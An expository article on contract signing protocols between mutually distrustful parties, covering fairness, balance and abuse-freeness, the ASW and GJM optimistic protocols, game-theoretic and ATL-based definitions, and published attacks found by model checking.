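# Fairness, balance and abuse-freeness in contract signing between rational agents

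## The problem of exchanging signatures, and the ideas needed to analyse it

A contract signing protocol is a set of rules by which two parties who do not trust each other exchange digital signatures on an agreed text. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key, so a party who holds the other's signature can later prove that the other agreed. Contract signing is a kind of fair exchange, as are certified e-mail (a message for a receipt) and online sales (goods for a payment). Cryptographers have worked on the problem since at least 1980. Around 2000, some researchers also began to treat it as a game, since each signer makes choices during the exchange and cares how it ends.

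### Why the order of messages matters

In the simplest protocol, Alice sends Bob her signature on the contract, and Bob replies with his. These two messages suffice if both are honest, but Bob can stop after receiving the first. Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* gives the example of a contract in which Alice offers to sell Bob her house. If Bob stays silent after Alice signs, she cannot safely sell to anyone else, because he may later produce both signatures and claim the house. A clause that voids the contract unless Bob countersigns within a day does not solve the problem, because Bob can insist that he sent his signature in time and that Alice is pretending she never got it.

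People who sign on paper mostly avoid this trouble because they sign in the same place at the same time, as Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie point out in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*. Signatures cannot be exchanged simultaneously over a network, because each consists of many bits that take time to send, and the connection may fail or the sender may stop partway through, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange*. They assume an asynchronous network, in which messages eventually arrive but nobody knows a limit on the delay. So while Alice waits for Bob's reply, she cannot tell whether the connection is slow or Bob has quit.

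Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties cannot exchange signatures fairly on their own, whatever messages they send, and Pagnia and colleagues retell the argument. Suppose a fair protocol exists. It must end, so there is some round *n* in which Alice first gets enough information to produce Bob's signature. Bob distrusts her, so he will take part in round *n* only if an earlier round has already given him her signature. But then he could have stopped after that earlier round and withheld his own, so the protocol was not fair. If Bob is less careful and sends his signature first, Alice can stop before sending hers. Either way, the exchange passes through a state in which only one of them has the other's signature.

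The proof does not cover every protocol. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) states the result for protocols with one decisive transmission, before which the receiver cannot compute a single bit of the signature and after which he can compute all of it. The paper's own protocol uses random choices, releases secrets bit by bit, and gives a weaker guarantee than fairness. With very high probability, at every stage each signer could compute the other's signature with about the same amount of work. This guarantee is useful only if the signers have similar computing power, which the paper assumes. Garay and colleagues add that such gradual release is inefficient, and that a signer who stops receiving messages never learns whether the other is still working towards the contract.

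Pagnia and Gärtner gave a second proof in 1999. According to Mitchell's lecture slides *Contract-Signing Protocols* (2008), they related fair exchange to consensus, the task of getting several computers to settle on one common value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had already shown that no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one computer may fail. Signers face a similar task, since they must both end up with "contract" or both with "no contract". Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, parties who may misbehave cannot solve fair exchange unless there is an identified participant whom everyone trusts from the start.

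### A third party, kept in reserve

With such a participant, fairness is easy to achieve. Alice and Bob each send their signature to the third party, which forwards them once it has both. Pagnia and colleagues require that the signers know what procedure the third party follows, so that it cannot conspire with one of them, and that it eventually answer every request.

A third party that handles every contract is expensive. It has to run around the clock, carry all the traffic, and archive proof of what it did in case a customer sues, and Micali expects users to end up paying for all of this. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues also mention delay and privacy in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*. Even and colleagues describe an old way to reduce the third party's work, which is to use a passive cancellation centre. The signers exchange signatures directly, and the contract binds them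 only if neither has cancelled it at the centre within a stated period.

Since the late 1990s, designers have mostly preferred optimistic protocols, the term used in Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* for protocols in which the third party steps in only if a signer cheats or crashes. Typically, each signer first sends a promise, a message that commits the sender to signing but is not yet a signature on the contract, and then they exchange signatures. If a message doesn't arrive, a signer can ask the third party either to abort (cancel the exchange) or to resolve (issue a binding contract from the promises). Micali, who holds patents on schemes of this kind, argues that disputes will be rare because a cheater gains nothing. He may well be right, but his argument depends on what signers want, whereas the impossibility proofs concern what they are able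 to do.

### Five properties, and how a protocol can lack them

Fairness means that either both signers obtain a valid contract or neither does. The two-message exchange violates it whenever Bob keeps Alice's signature and sends nothing back. Some authors accept a lower standard called weak fairness, in which a signer who loses out only gets evidence to take to court. Pagnia and colleagues warn that in most countries it was still unclear what evidence a court would accept.

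A protocol in which nobody sends anything is perfectly fair but never produces a contract, so designers also require effectiveness, meaning that both signers obtain a valid contract. They can't require this of every run, because either signer may change their mind. They usually require only that the exchange succeeds if both signers follow the rules and neither gives up waiting.

Timeliness means that each signer can always end the exchange without the other's help. Chadha and colleagues give the Boyd-Foo payment protocol as an example that lacks this property. In it, Alice releases information that Bob can later take to the third party to obtain her signature. If Bob then goes quiet, she may wait forever without learning whether she has a deal. A fixed deadline is a poor solution because, according to Asokan and colleagues, a long one keeps one player waiting and a short one exposes the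 other to cheating.

A protocol that always ends fairly can still be unbalanced, because one signer may gain an advantage during the exchange. A signer has an advantage when he or she has both a strategy to complete the contract and a strategy to prevent its completion, and a protocol is balanced if no signer can reach such a position. In an example from Chadha and colleagues, a stockbroker promises to sell shares at a certain price and the buyer promises to buy them, which ties up the buyer's money. If the buyer is optimistic, meaning that he waits for the broker's next message before turning to the third party, she can use the time to look for a customer who will sell her the shares for less. If she finds one, she completes the sale. If she does not, she tells the third party that the buyer never answered, and it cancels the exchange. The exchange is fair because either both have a signed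 contract or neither does, but only the broker could choose the outcome.

The broker could do more with her advantage if she could prove it. Abuse-freeness means that no signer can convince an outsider that he or she has an advantage. *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing* (Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov, 2005) describes an Alice who wants to sell her house to Charlie and starts a contract with Bob only to push up Charlie's offer. Charlie has little reason to raise his offer on her word alone, but if Bob's promise is an ordinary signature, she can show it to Charlie, who can check it himself.

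### The exchange as a game

All five properties concern what signers can do or will end up with, and game theory has exact terms for both. In *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols*, Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor model two protocols as small games: the two-message exchange and the exchange through a third party who is always involved. They assume secure channels, so any trouble comes from the signers rather than an eavesdropper.

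The players are Alice and Bob. The third party also takes part, but it has only one possible action. A strategy is a plan that fixes a player's action at every point where the player has a choice. Alice and Bob each have two strategies: Sign, which means following the protocol, and Stop, which means quitting before sending a signature. One strategy for each player determines an outcome, which here is who ends up with whose signature. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player. Jamroga and colleagues give 3 to a signer who gets the other's signature without giving their own, 2 to each if the exchange succeeds, 1 to each if neither gives a signature, and 0 to a signer who gives a signature and receives none.

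| Alice | Bob | Two messages, no third party | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Through the third party | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | no exchange | 1, 1 | no exchange | 1, 1 |
| Stop | Sign | no exchange | 1, 1 | no exchange | 1, 1 |
| Sign | Stop | only Bob has a signature | 0, 3 | no exchange | 1, 1 |
| Sign | Sign | both have signatures | 2, 2 | both have signatures | 2, 2 |

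The designer's goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, which Jamroga and colleagues call the objective. For fairness, the set contains "no exchange" and "both have signatures", and for effectiveness it contains only "both have signatures".

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the two-message game, both signing is not an equilibrium, because Bob can stop and get 3 instead of 2. Both stopping is the only equilibrium. If Alice alone switched to signing, she would fall from 1 to 0, and if Bob alone switched, nothing would change. The two-message protocol is therefore fair under Nash equilibrium, but only because Alice foresees that Bob would stop, and nobody signs. With the third party, both signing becomes an equilibrium. Both stopping remains one, since a player who switches alone still gets 1.

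Nash equilibrium is one example of a solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations of strategies count as rational. The choice of solution concept can change whether a protocol counts as fair and effective. Halpern and Rong proposed a more cooperative concept for players who will take a risk to reach a better result. Jamroga and colleagues note that this concept selects mutual signing in the two-message game, so the same protocol is fair and effective under it.

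Exchanging items simultaneously would not by itself remove the temptation to cheat. Melissen (2013), in *Game Theory and Logic for Non-repudiation Protocols and Attack Analysis*, imagines two competitors who send each other business information at the same time. Useful information is worth 5,000 euros to the receiver and costs the sender 1,000. If both send something useful, each gains 4,000. But each does better by sending something useless, gaining 5,000 instead of 4,000 if the other sends useful information, and breaking even instead of losing 1,000 if the other does not. In equilibrium, therefore, neither gains anything. Signers who meet in person can read what they are getting, but online someone has to check the items before they are exchanged.

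### What a signer can force, and what a signer would choose

One can study these games without looking at the payoffs, by asking only what a signer can bring about whatever the opponent does. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* defines fairness as the requirement that, whenever Bob has Alice's signature, Alice and the third party together have a strategy that gets her Bob's. Participants who choose their strategies jointly form a coalition. This test requires no assumptions about Bob's motives, because Alice's strategy must work whatever Bob does, even if he acts out of spite or his computer malfunctions.

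The other approach is to ask what signers with given payoffs would choose, under some solution concept. Jamroga and colleagues favour this approach because they think the test of ability is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

The test of ability can be too strict, because it counts attacks that hurt the attacker. Suppose Bob would lose Alice's regular business if he kept her signature without sending his own, so that doing this is worth 1.5 to him instead of 3. Replying honestly is still worth 2. Both signing is now a Nash equilibrium, even with no third party, and Alice has good reason to expect a reply. The protocol still fails the test, because Bob *can* stop after receiving her signature. Melissen suggests that we might still call a system secure when an attack does the attacker more harm than good.

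A definition of fairness that only requires a defence to exist can also be too weak, because its owner may have no rational reason to use it. Suppose Bob has Alice's signature, Alice has nothing, and the third party can issue a binding contract that would raise her payoff from 0 to 2 before fees. If the third party's fee costs her the equivalent of 3, she does better by accepting the loss. The protocol still counts as fair because she has a strategy that restores fairness, but Bob can cheat her if he knows about the fee.

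Coalitions also raise a problem unrelated to cost, because two players can have a joint strategy for a good outcome and still settle on a bad one. Jamroga and colleagues illustrate this with a game called HiLo, in which two players each pick one of two options. If both pick the first, they get, say, 100 each; if both pick the second, they get 1 each; if they differ, they get nothing. Together they have a strategy for reaching 100, but both picking the second option is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. The exchange through the third party has a similar structure, and in its poor equilibrium both signers stop. One could fairly object that sensible players would never settle for the poor equilibrium, and Jamroga and colleagues do consider a solution concept that discards any equilibrium that is worse for everybody than another. Under that concept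 both signers sign, but real signers may not coordinate so well, particularly if they have never dealt with each other before.

An analysis of incentives also depends on getting the payoffs right, and Jamroga and colleagues admit that the exact figures are often unknown. In the two-message exchange, for example, Bob has reason to reply if he gains 1.5 by walking away, but not if he gains 3.

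## Two optimistic protocols step by step

Researchers who propose a definition of fairness, balance or abuse-freeness often test it on two optimistic protocols, ASW and GJM. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner published ASW in 1998, and Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie published GJM in 1999. The protocols have the same message order and differ mainly in what a promise consists of.

### The four messages of ASW

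Before the protocol starts, Alice and Bob agree on the contract text and a third party. They also need a one-way hash function h, which turns any string into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute h(*x*) from *x*, but nobody can feasibly recover *x* from h(*x*) or find two strings with the same hash. Alice can therefore pick a random number *x*, send only h(*x*), and reveal *x* later. Bob can then check that *x* matches the hash, and Alice cannot substitute another number.

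Asokan (1998), in *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, gives the messages in full. Here *x* is Alice's random number and *y* is Bob's.

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | her promise: her signature on both signers' public keys, the third party's name, the text and h(*x*) |
| 2 | Bob | his promise: his signature on Alice's whole promise and h(*y*) |
| 3 | Alice | *x* |
| 4 | Bob | *y* |

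At the end each signer has both promises and both secret numbers, and these four items make up the standard contract. A replacement contract, which is the third party's signature on the two promises, is equally binding. Two ordinary signatures on the text would not count as a contract, so anyone who might have to enforce the deal must accept these two forms in advance. Asokan calls the protocol invasive for this reason.

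If the protocol omitted the fourth message and counted Bob's promise together with *x* as a contract, Alice could cheat. She already knows *x*, so she would have a contract as soon as Bob's promise arrived, and she could then ask the third party to cancel before Bob had anything. Allowing only Bob to cancel would protect him, but Alice would have no way to end the exchange if he stopped responding. Asokan cites a proof by Pfitzmann and colleagues that every optimistic contract signing protocol for an asynchronous network needs at least four messages.

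### Abort and resolve

Each signer decides alone how long to wait, so they do not need synchronised clocks. Bob can quit before he sends his promise, because he has not yet committed to anything. If Alice has sent her promise and gets no reply, she can ask the third party to abort by sending it her signature on the word "aborted" and her promise. Bob has no right to abort. A signer who has both promises can ask the third party to resolve by sending it both. Bob does this if *x* does not arrive, and Alice does it if *y* does not arrive.

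The third party keeps a permanent record of every exchange that anyone has asked it about, filed under Alice's promise. It handles one request at a time, and the first request about an exchange permanently fixes the outcome.

| Third party's record | Reply to Alice's abort request | Reply to a resolve request from either signer |
|---|---|---|
| none | records "aborted", sends an abort token | records "resolved", sends a replacement contract |
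| aborted | sends the abort token | sends the abort token |
| resolved | sends the replacement contract | sends the replacement contract |

The abort token is the third party's signature on Alice's abort request. It commits the third party never to issue a replacement contract for this exchange, but it does not prove that Alice and Bob have no contract. Shmatikov and Mitchell point out in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* that a dishonest Alice can complete all four messages with Bob and then ask for an abort, which leaves her with both a contract and an abort token. Bob has his contract too, so the exchange is fair, but a court would be wrong to accept the token as proof of cancellation.

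ASW satisfies timeliness because each signer can quit, abort or resolve whenever the other stops responding. According to Asokan, earlier optimistic protocols had this property only if the network was reliable, since only the signer who sent the first item could call on the third party.

### Three runs

When both signers are honest and the messages arrive in time, the signers exchange promises, then *x* and *y*. Both then have the standard contract without having contacted the third party.

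Suppose Bob goes silent after receiving Alice's promise, and she asks for an abort. If Bob has dropped out, the third party has no record of the exchange, so it marks it as aborted and sends her the abort token. Bob still has her promise, but he cannot assemble a standard contract without *x*. If he wrote his own promise and asked the third party to resolve, he would only get the abort token, so neither signer has a contract. But Bob may have gone silent because he took both promises straight to the third party and collected a replacement contract. Alice's abort request then comes too late, and the third party sends her the same replacement contract, so both signers are bound and can prove it.

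In the remaining run, Alice goes silent after receiving Bob's promise, so Bob asks the third party to resolve. If Alice has not already aborted, he receives a replacement contract, and she can get a copy whenever she asks. If she has aborted, he receives the abort token and neither of them has a contract. Alice cannot have the standard contract because Bob reveals *y* only after he has seen *x*, and the third party issues no replacement after an abort.

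Bob can also stop one step later, after receiving *x*, which gives him a complete standard contract. Alice then asks the third party to resolve. Only Alice could have aborted the exchange, and if she is honest she has not done so, so the third party must give her a replacement contract.

These arguments establish fairness but not balance. While Bob waits for *x*, Alice can still choose between resolving and aborting, and the same is true in GJM. The third party also needs a rule for when an abort request and a resolve request arrive at the same time. In *A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols*, Kähler, Küsters and Wilke (2006) showed that both protocols are unbalanced under either rule, and that the rule only determines which signer they are unbalanced for.

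### If the third party cheats

The runs above assume an honest third party. ASW gives some protection against a dishonest one, because the third party signs its replies. If the third party gives Alice an abort token and Bob a replacement contract, it has signed two contradictory statements about the same promise. Once Bob tries to enforce his contract, Alice can produce her token and prove that the third party cheated.

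A third party that never answers leaves no such evidence. Asokan therefore has to assume that somebody can force it to reply, and admits this is a strong assumption. One way to satisfy this assumption is to send requests and replies over a broadcast channel where witnesses can see whether the third party answered.

Some signers may prefer a contract that does not reveal that they needed the third party's help. Asokan describes a variant in which Alice's promise contains, instead of the hash, an encryption of *x* that the third party can open. When Bob asks to resolve, the third party decrypts *x* and gives it to him, so his contract looks like one signed without the third party's help. But the contract then lacks the third party's signature, which Alice would need as evidence if the third party cheated.

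### A flaw that model checking found

Asokan argued for fairness case by case, much as above. Such an argument can miss a case, so Shmatikov and Mitchell searched for attacks with a model checker, a program that tests whether a given condition holds in every state a system can reach. Their attacker controls the network and can intercept, store, recombine and resend messages, but cannot forge a signature or reverse a hash. They modelled a dishonest signer by giving the attacker that signer's private key. They also had to limit the attacker to two requests to the third party per exchange to keep the number of states finite. Such a search can find attacks but cannot prove that none exist.

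The program found no violation of fairness in a single exchange between honest signers. When Shmatikov and Mitchell made Bob dishonest, it found a way for him to leave Alice with a contract that does not match his own:

1. Alice sends her promise.
2. Bob picks two random numbers, *y* and *y*′, and writes a promise for each. He sends the promise that contains h(*y*) and keeps the other to himself.
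3. Alice replies with *x*, and Bob goes silent.
4. Bob now has a valid standard contract made up of Alice's promise, *x*, the promise he never sent, and *y*′.
5. Alice asks the third party to resolve, and gets a replacement contract based on the promise that Bob did send.

The two contracts have the same text and are both valid under the protocol's rules, but they contain different promises from Bob. Shmatikov and Mitchell consider it unclear how anyone should enforce them. One could say that the exchange was fair, since both signers have a valid contract, and Shmatikov and Mitchell were not sure that the attack violates what the designers intended.

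When Shmatikov and Mitchell allowed two exchanges instead of one, the program found a replay attack that is harder to excuse. An attacker records Alice's promise and *x* during an ordinary exchange with Bob. Later the attacker resends the promise to Bob. Bob answers with a new promise, the attacker sends the old *x*, and Bob reveals his new number. Bob now has a fresh contract with Alice, who knows nothing about it. She cannot obtain a replacement contract, because she never received Bob's new promise. Shmatikov and Mitchell give the example of a retailer who regularly orders the same supplies under identical contracts. The attacker could place a false order in the retailer's name, and the supplier would have what looks like proof of it. A date in the contract might expose the fraud, but the protocol does not require one.

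Asokan had argued that if Bob has *x*, Alice must have revealed it. This is true even in the replay attack, but there she revealed it in a different exchange. Both attacks work because *x* is not tied to any particular promise from Bob. The repair replaces the bare numbers in the last two messages with signed statements. Alice signs *x* together with h(*y*), and Bob signs *y* together with h(*x*). Bob can then no longer combine *x* with the promise he kept back, and an old message from Alice will not match his new number. Shmatikov and Mitchell ran the search again on the repaired protocol and found no new attacks.

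### GJM and its private contract signatures

An ASW promise is an ordinary signature, so whoever receives it can show it to Charlie. Garay and colleagues kept the order of the messages but replaced the promises with a new kind of signature called a private contract signature. GJM is abuse-free and ASW is not, by the definition of Kähler and colleagues.

A private contract signature that Alice makes for Bob proves nothing to Charlie, because Bob could have forged it himself. Either Alice or the third party can convert it into an ordinary signature that anyone can check. As soon as Bob receives it, he can verify that the third party is able to convert it, without contacting anyone.

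Garay and colleagues designed a signature that convinces Bob even though he could have forged it. Alice encrypts the number 1 so that only the third party can decrypt it. She then attaches a proof that either the encrypted number is 1 and the proof's author can sign for Alice, or it is 2 and the author can sign for Bob. The proof does not reveal which half is true. Bob knows that he did not write it, so he concludes that Alice did. Charlie cannot rule out that Bob encrypted a 2 and wrote the proof himself.

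To convert the signature, someone must prove that the encrypted number is 1. Alice can do so because she encrypted it, and the third party can because it has the decryption key. The security proof assumes that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard, and it treats the hash function as perfectly random. The method restricts signers to one family of signatures. An earlier protocol by Asokan and colleagues works with most of the signatures in common use, but it is slower. To reduce its chance of failure to 1 in 2^*k*, each side must carry out 2*k* + 4 exponentiations (the step that takes the most computation), compared with 32 in GJM for any level of security.

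Apart from this, an exchange under GJM runs much like one under ASW.

| Step | ASW | GJM |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | ordinary signature on the text and a hash | private contract signature on the text |
| Completing the contract | reveal the secret number | convert one's own promise into an ordinary signature |
| Resolve request | both promises | the other signer's promise and one's own ordinary signature |
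| What the third party issues | its own signature on both promises | the other signer's promise, converted into an ordinary signature |

Alice aborts by sending the third party a signed request, which it countersigns and stores. If Bob resolves first, the third party checks his signature, stores it, and gives him the converted form of Alice's promise. When Alice later asks for an abort, the third party sends her Bob's stored signature instead. So if Bob goes silent after her promise, she ends up with a contract if and only if he does, as in ASW.

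Garay and colleagues let the signers choose whether a conversion by the third party can be distinguished from one by the signer. If it can, the third party is meant to be accountable, since an abort token and a contract it converted would contradict each other. Mitchell describes a case in which this fails. Alice aborts, and Bob, unaware of this, sends a resolve request that includes his ordinary signature. The third party sends him the abort token but secretly passes his signature to Alice. She now has a contract and he does not, and because Bob made the signature himself, nothing on it implicates the third party. Bob can prevent this by sending only his private contract signature. A dishonest third party would then have to convert it before Alice could use it, and the conversion would expose the third party.

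### What the network has to deliver

In both protocols, an attacker may control the connection between Alice and Bob and block every message on it. The protocols remain fair under this attack but are no longer effective. Both assume that messages between an honest signer and the third party eventually arrive, but an attacker can delay them for any finite time. Asokan calls such a channel resilient. Without a resilient channel, Bob could collect a replacement contract and then block Alice's requests to the third party forever.

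Garay and colleagues also require the channel to the third party to be private. Otherwise Alice could abort, then read Bob's resolve request and take his signature from it, even if the third party were honest. Asokan likewise assumed that outsiders cannot read the messages in ASW, but Shmatikov and Mitchell found no attack on the repaired version even when the attacker could read every message.

Because delays have no fixed limit, Alice cannot count on her right to abort. An attacker can delay her abort request until Bob has resolved, and the third party will then send her a replacement contract. Shmatikov and Mitchell do not treat this as unfair, since Bob is bound as well. But once Alice sends her promise, she may be bound by the contract even if she never hears from Bob.

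## Fairness as a strategy that works against any opponent

Asokan's argument for ASW and Shmatikov and Mitchell's search for attacks both examined the exchange one run at a time. But fairness also depends on what Alice could have done but did not do. Suppose Bob receives *x* and goes silent, and Alice then waits forever. She ends up without a contract, but only because she never asked the third party for one. Distinguishing this run from one in which Bob could cheat her requires a game tree, which also includes the choices that players did not make.

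### From a protocol to a game tree

The root of the tree is the state before anyone has sent a message. Each branch is a step that a participant could take next, and each path from the root is a possible run. If Alice is honest, her branches are the steps the protocol permits, including waiting. A dishonest Bob can also send any message he can construct, in any order, and continue when the rules require him to stop. The third party never has more than one branch, because the rules fix its reply to every request.

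In the tree for ASW, Bob can get a contract before Alice does, either by withholding *y* or by asking the third party to resolve. Alice can protect herself in both cases with the same strategy of turning to the third party when the next message fails to arrive.

The definition of fairness in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* requires Alice and the third party to have such a strategy at every point of the tree where Bob has her signature. Chadha and colleagues compare this kind of definition with three others in their study of multi-party protocols.

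| Version of fairness | What has to hold for Alice |
|---|---|
| Strong | once Bob has her signature, she gets his on every path from there |
| Strategic | once Bob has her signature, she has a strategy that gets her his |
| Weak | once Bob has her signature, at least one path from there gets her his |
| Invariant | if she has stopped and Bob has her signature, then she has his |

Each version implies the one below it. ASW fails the strong version if Alice is free to wait forever, and the models that Chadha and colleagues built fail it for the same reason. The weak version is easier to satisfy because it requires only one good path, which may depend on Bob's goodwill. The invariant version is easier still, and even the two-message exchange satisfies it if the rules forbid Alice to stop before she has Bob's signature. If Bob takes her signature and goes silent, she waits forever and never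 reaches a state to which the condition applies.

The invariant version of fairness implies the strategic version if the protocol is timely for Alice, meaning that she always has a strategy to stop. In any state where Bob has her signature, she can follow that strategy. Bob will still have her signature when she stops, so by the invariant she must have his by then. Her strategy for stopping is therefore also a strategy for getting his signature. Chadha and colleagues used this argument to prove that the strategic, weak and invariant versions are equivalent in any protocol that is timely for Alice.

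The equivalence is useful because a single bad run is enough to refute an invariant. Refuting a claim about strategies means showing that each of Alice's strategies fails against some behaviour of Bob's, which a single run generally can't show. Shmatikov and Mitchell had already checked an invariant of this kind, without working out how it relates to strategies.

### A formula of Kremer and Raskin

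Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, in 1997 to express what a group of players can bring about whatever the others do. A formula names a coalition in double angle brackets and then a goal. ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩◇*p* means that Alice has a strategy that eventually makes *p* true on every run in which she follows it, and ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩□*p* means that she has a strategy that keeps *p* true forever. An empty coalition can force only what happens on every run, and a coalition of all the players can bring about anything that happens on some run. The strong, strategic and weak versions of fairness therefore differ only in the coalition that has to get Alice her signature, which is empty in the strong version, Alice alone in the strategic version and all the players in the weak version.

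Kremer and Raskin (2001), in *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols*, used ATL to analyse protocols in which a sender and a receiver exchange evidence, so that neither can later deny having taken part. They extended the method to contract signing in *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (2002), which is mainly about abuse-freeness. Their fairness formula for Alice appears in UT Austin's *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols*, a set of lecture slides, as

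¬⟨⟨B, Com⟩⟩◇(contractA ∧ ¬⟨⟨A_h⟩⟩◇contractB)

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨B, Com⟩⟩ | Bob and the communication channels together have no strategy |
| ◇( … ) | to reach a state in which |
| contractA | Bob has Alice's signature |
| ∧ ¬⟨⟨A_h⟩⟩ | and honest Alice has no strategy |
| ◇contractB | to reach a state in which she has Bob's signature |

The channels count as a player on Bob's side, so he can time message delivery as he likes. How much this helps him depends on the type of channel. UT Austin distinguishes unreliable channels, which may delay a message forever, from resilient ones, which eventually deliver it, and operational ones, which deliver it at once. The *h* restricts Alice to steps that an honest signer may take, so a defence that requires her to break the rules does not count. The third party is not in her coalition because it has only one strategy, so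 adding it would change nothing.

Kremer and Raskin's formula is weaker than strategic fairness. It rules out only the unfair states that Bob can force, whereas strategic fairness must hold in every reachable state, including those that Alice reaches through her own bad choices. A protocol that gives Alice a harmless option and a foolish one can therefore satisfy the formula but fail strategic fairness.

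Jamroga, Mauw and Melissen (2012), in *Fairness in Non-Repudiation Protocols*, consider the strategic version of fairness an awkward compromise. Alice doesn't need protection from her own bad choices if she chooses sensibly. If she chooses badly, she needs the strong version, because a strategy that she may never use is little help.

### What Mocha computes

Kremer and Raskin checked their formulas with Mocha, a model checker for ATL. The user describes each player by a list of commands, each with a condition for using it. At each step every player picks a command whose condition holds, and these choices together determine the next state. In one model by Chadha and colleagues, an honest signer may send a first promise only after receiving the promises due from the others, while a dishonest signer may send it at any time before quitting.

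A model checker can work backwards to find out whether Alice can force a goal. Suppose that the goal is for her to have a contract, and that requests reach the third party at once. The program first marks all states in which she has a contract. Then it repeatedly marks every state from which she can ensure that the next state is marked, until it finds no more. In ASW, it marks the states in which the third party has received a valid resolve request from her and nobody has aborted, because the third party's only move is to send her a contract. It then marks the states in which she can make such a request, including the one in which Bob has *x* and has gone silent. When the program finishes, the marked states are exactly those from which Alice has a winning strategy.

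To check the whole formula, the program does this twice. The second time, the goal for Bob and the channels is to reach a state in which Bob has Alice's signature and she has no winning strategy. If they cannot force the game into such a state from the start, the protocol is fair as the formula defines it.

In the journal version of their first paper, Kremer and Raskin (2003) used this method to find flaws in three published protocols: an optimistic protocol by Zhou and Gollmann, the certified e-mail protocol of Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, and a multi-party protocol by Markowitch and Kremer.

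Mocha's answer is exact only for the model it checks. Chadha and colleagues modelled a single exchange, assumed private channels, and reduced the cryptography to rules about which messages a signer needs to produce another. Their models would therefore miss an attack like the replay on ASW, which combines messages from two exchanges. Kähler, Küsters and Truderung proved that a program can in principle check such properties even against an attacker who controls the network and can build infinitely many different messages. Their result covers all the properties that Kremer and Raskin formulated, under some reasonable assumptions about the protocol. But the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so the computing time can grow exponentially or faster with the size of the protocol.

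### Why more signers make fairness harder

With two signers, the third party can let the first request fix the outcome, but with three or more it sometimes has to reverse an abort. Suppose a dishonest signer obtains an abort token at the start and then continues the protocol. An honest signer, unaware of the abort, eventually sends out her signature and gets nothing back from the dishonest one. If the abort were final, the third party could not help her. But reversing an abort is dangerous too, because the signer who received the token may have been honest and may have stopped because of it.

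Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol (2000) solves this with numbered rounds. In each round, every signer sends a new promise to all the others. A signer who asks the third party for a contract in round five has to submit everybody's promises from round four. If another signer obtained an abort token in round three or earlier, that signer's round-four promise proves that he or she continued after being required to stop. The third party reverses an abort only if it has such proof against everyone who holds an abort token. Chadha and colleagues checked fairness and timeliness for two to five signers and found no errors. They did not test abuse-freeness, which the protocol was not designed to provide.

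Garay and MacKenzie's multi-party protocol (1999) is more complicated. It uses private contract signatures with levels, where a higher level shows that the signer has got further in the exchange. The signers are numbered and have different roles, and the highest-numbered signer starts. Three signers exchange 20 messages and can make 14 different resolve requests, while four signers exchange 41 messages and can make 36 different requests. The third party keeps one list of the signers who have received an abort token and a second list that it consults before reversing an abort. Garay and MacKenzie never clearly explained what the second list means.

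Chadha and colleagues found no fairness problem with three signers, but with four they found that three dishonest signers can cheat the remaining one. They discovered the first attack by hand, after noticing an error in the published proof of correctness. Mocha then found seven more. In one of the attacks, signers 1, 3 and 4 cheat signer 2:

1. Signer 3 asks for an abort at the start, receives a token, and carries on with the exchange anyway.
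2. As soon as signer 1 has a second-level promise from signer 2, signer 1 asks to resolve. The request contains only a first-level promise from signer 3, which an honest signer 3 could have sent before aborting, so the third party refuses. Its rules also make it put signer 2 on the second list, because of the level of her promise in this request. Signer 1 carries on too.
3. The exchange proceeds normally until signer 2 has sent third-level promises to all the others. She has third-level promises from signers 1 and 3 and a first-level promise from signer 4. Signers 3 and 4 now go silent.
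4. Signer 2 asks to resolve. Her evidence shows that signers 1 and 3 both carried on after receiving their tokens, and for anyone not on the second list it would be enough to reverse the abort. But she is on the list, so the third party applies a different test, which she fails. It sends her an abort token and will ignore any further request from her to resolve.
5. Signer 4 asks to resolve with third-level promises from all the others. Signer 4 is not on the second list, so the third party reverses the abort and issues a contract that includes signer 2's signature.

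Signer 2 follows every rule but ends up bound by a contract she does not have. Similar attacks are possible against signers 1 and 3, but Mocha found none against signer 4.

Mocha also found that just two dishonest signers among the four can arrange for one honest signer to receive all the signatures and the other to receive none, without obtaining all the signatures themselves. Chadha and colleagues still count this as unfair. A definition based on what signers are able to do must count it, because it ignores their motives. They found no problem when only one signer was dishonest.

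### An abort token that reveals too much

With three signers, the protocol was not abuse-free. When the third party refused a request, it also signed the list of everyone who had received an abort token. Suppose that signer 3 is optimistic and sends her first promises to signers 1 and 2. Signer 2 sends a promise to signer 1 and asks for an abort. Signer 1 then asks to resolve, and the third party refuses and sends a signed list containing signers 1 and 2.

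Signer 1 can show this list to Charlie. The rules never allow signer 1 to request an abort, so signer 1 must be on the list because of a resolve request. A resolve request must contain a promise from every other signer, and the third party checks these promises. Charlie cannot verify signer 3's private contract signature, but he can rely on the third party's check, so he knows that she has started to sign. Signers 1 and 2 can still end the exchange by quitting or complete it by continuing, and they can prove that signer 3 is taking part.

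Mocha did not find this attack while signer 3 was free to contact the third party at any time, because she could then act before the other two had finished. To find it, Chadha and colleagues had to add a player who decides when her waiting time runs out, and put this player in a coalition with signers 1 and 2. A simple repair is for the third party to leave the list out of its reply. Garay and MacKenzie suggested letting signer 1 request an abort instead, so that being on the list no longer proves anything about signer 3.

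### A repair that failed with five signers

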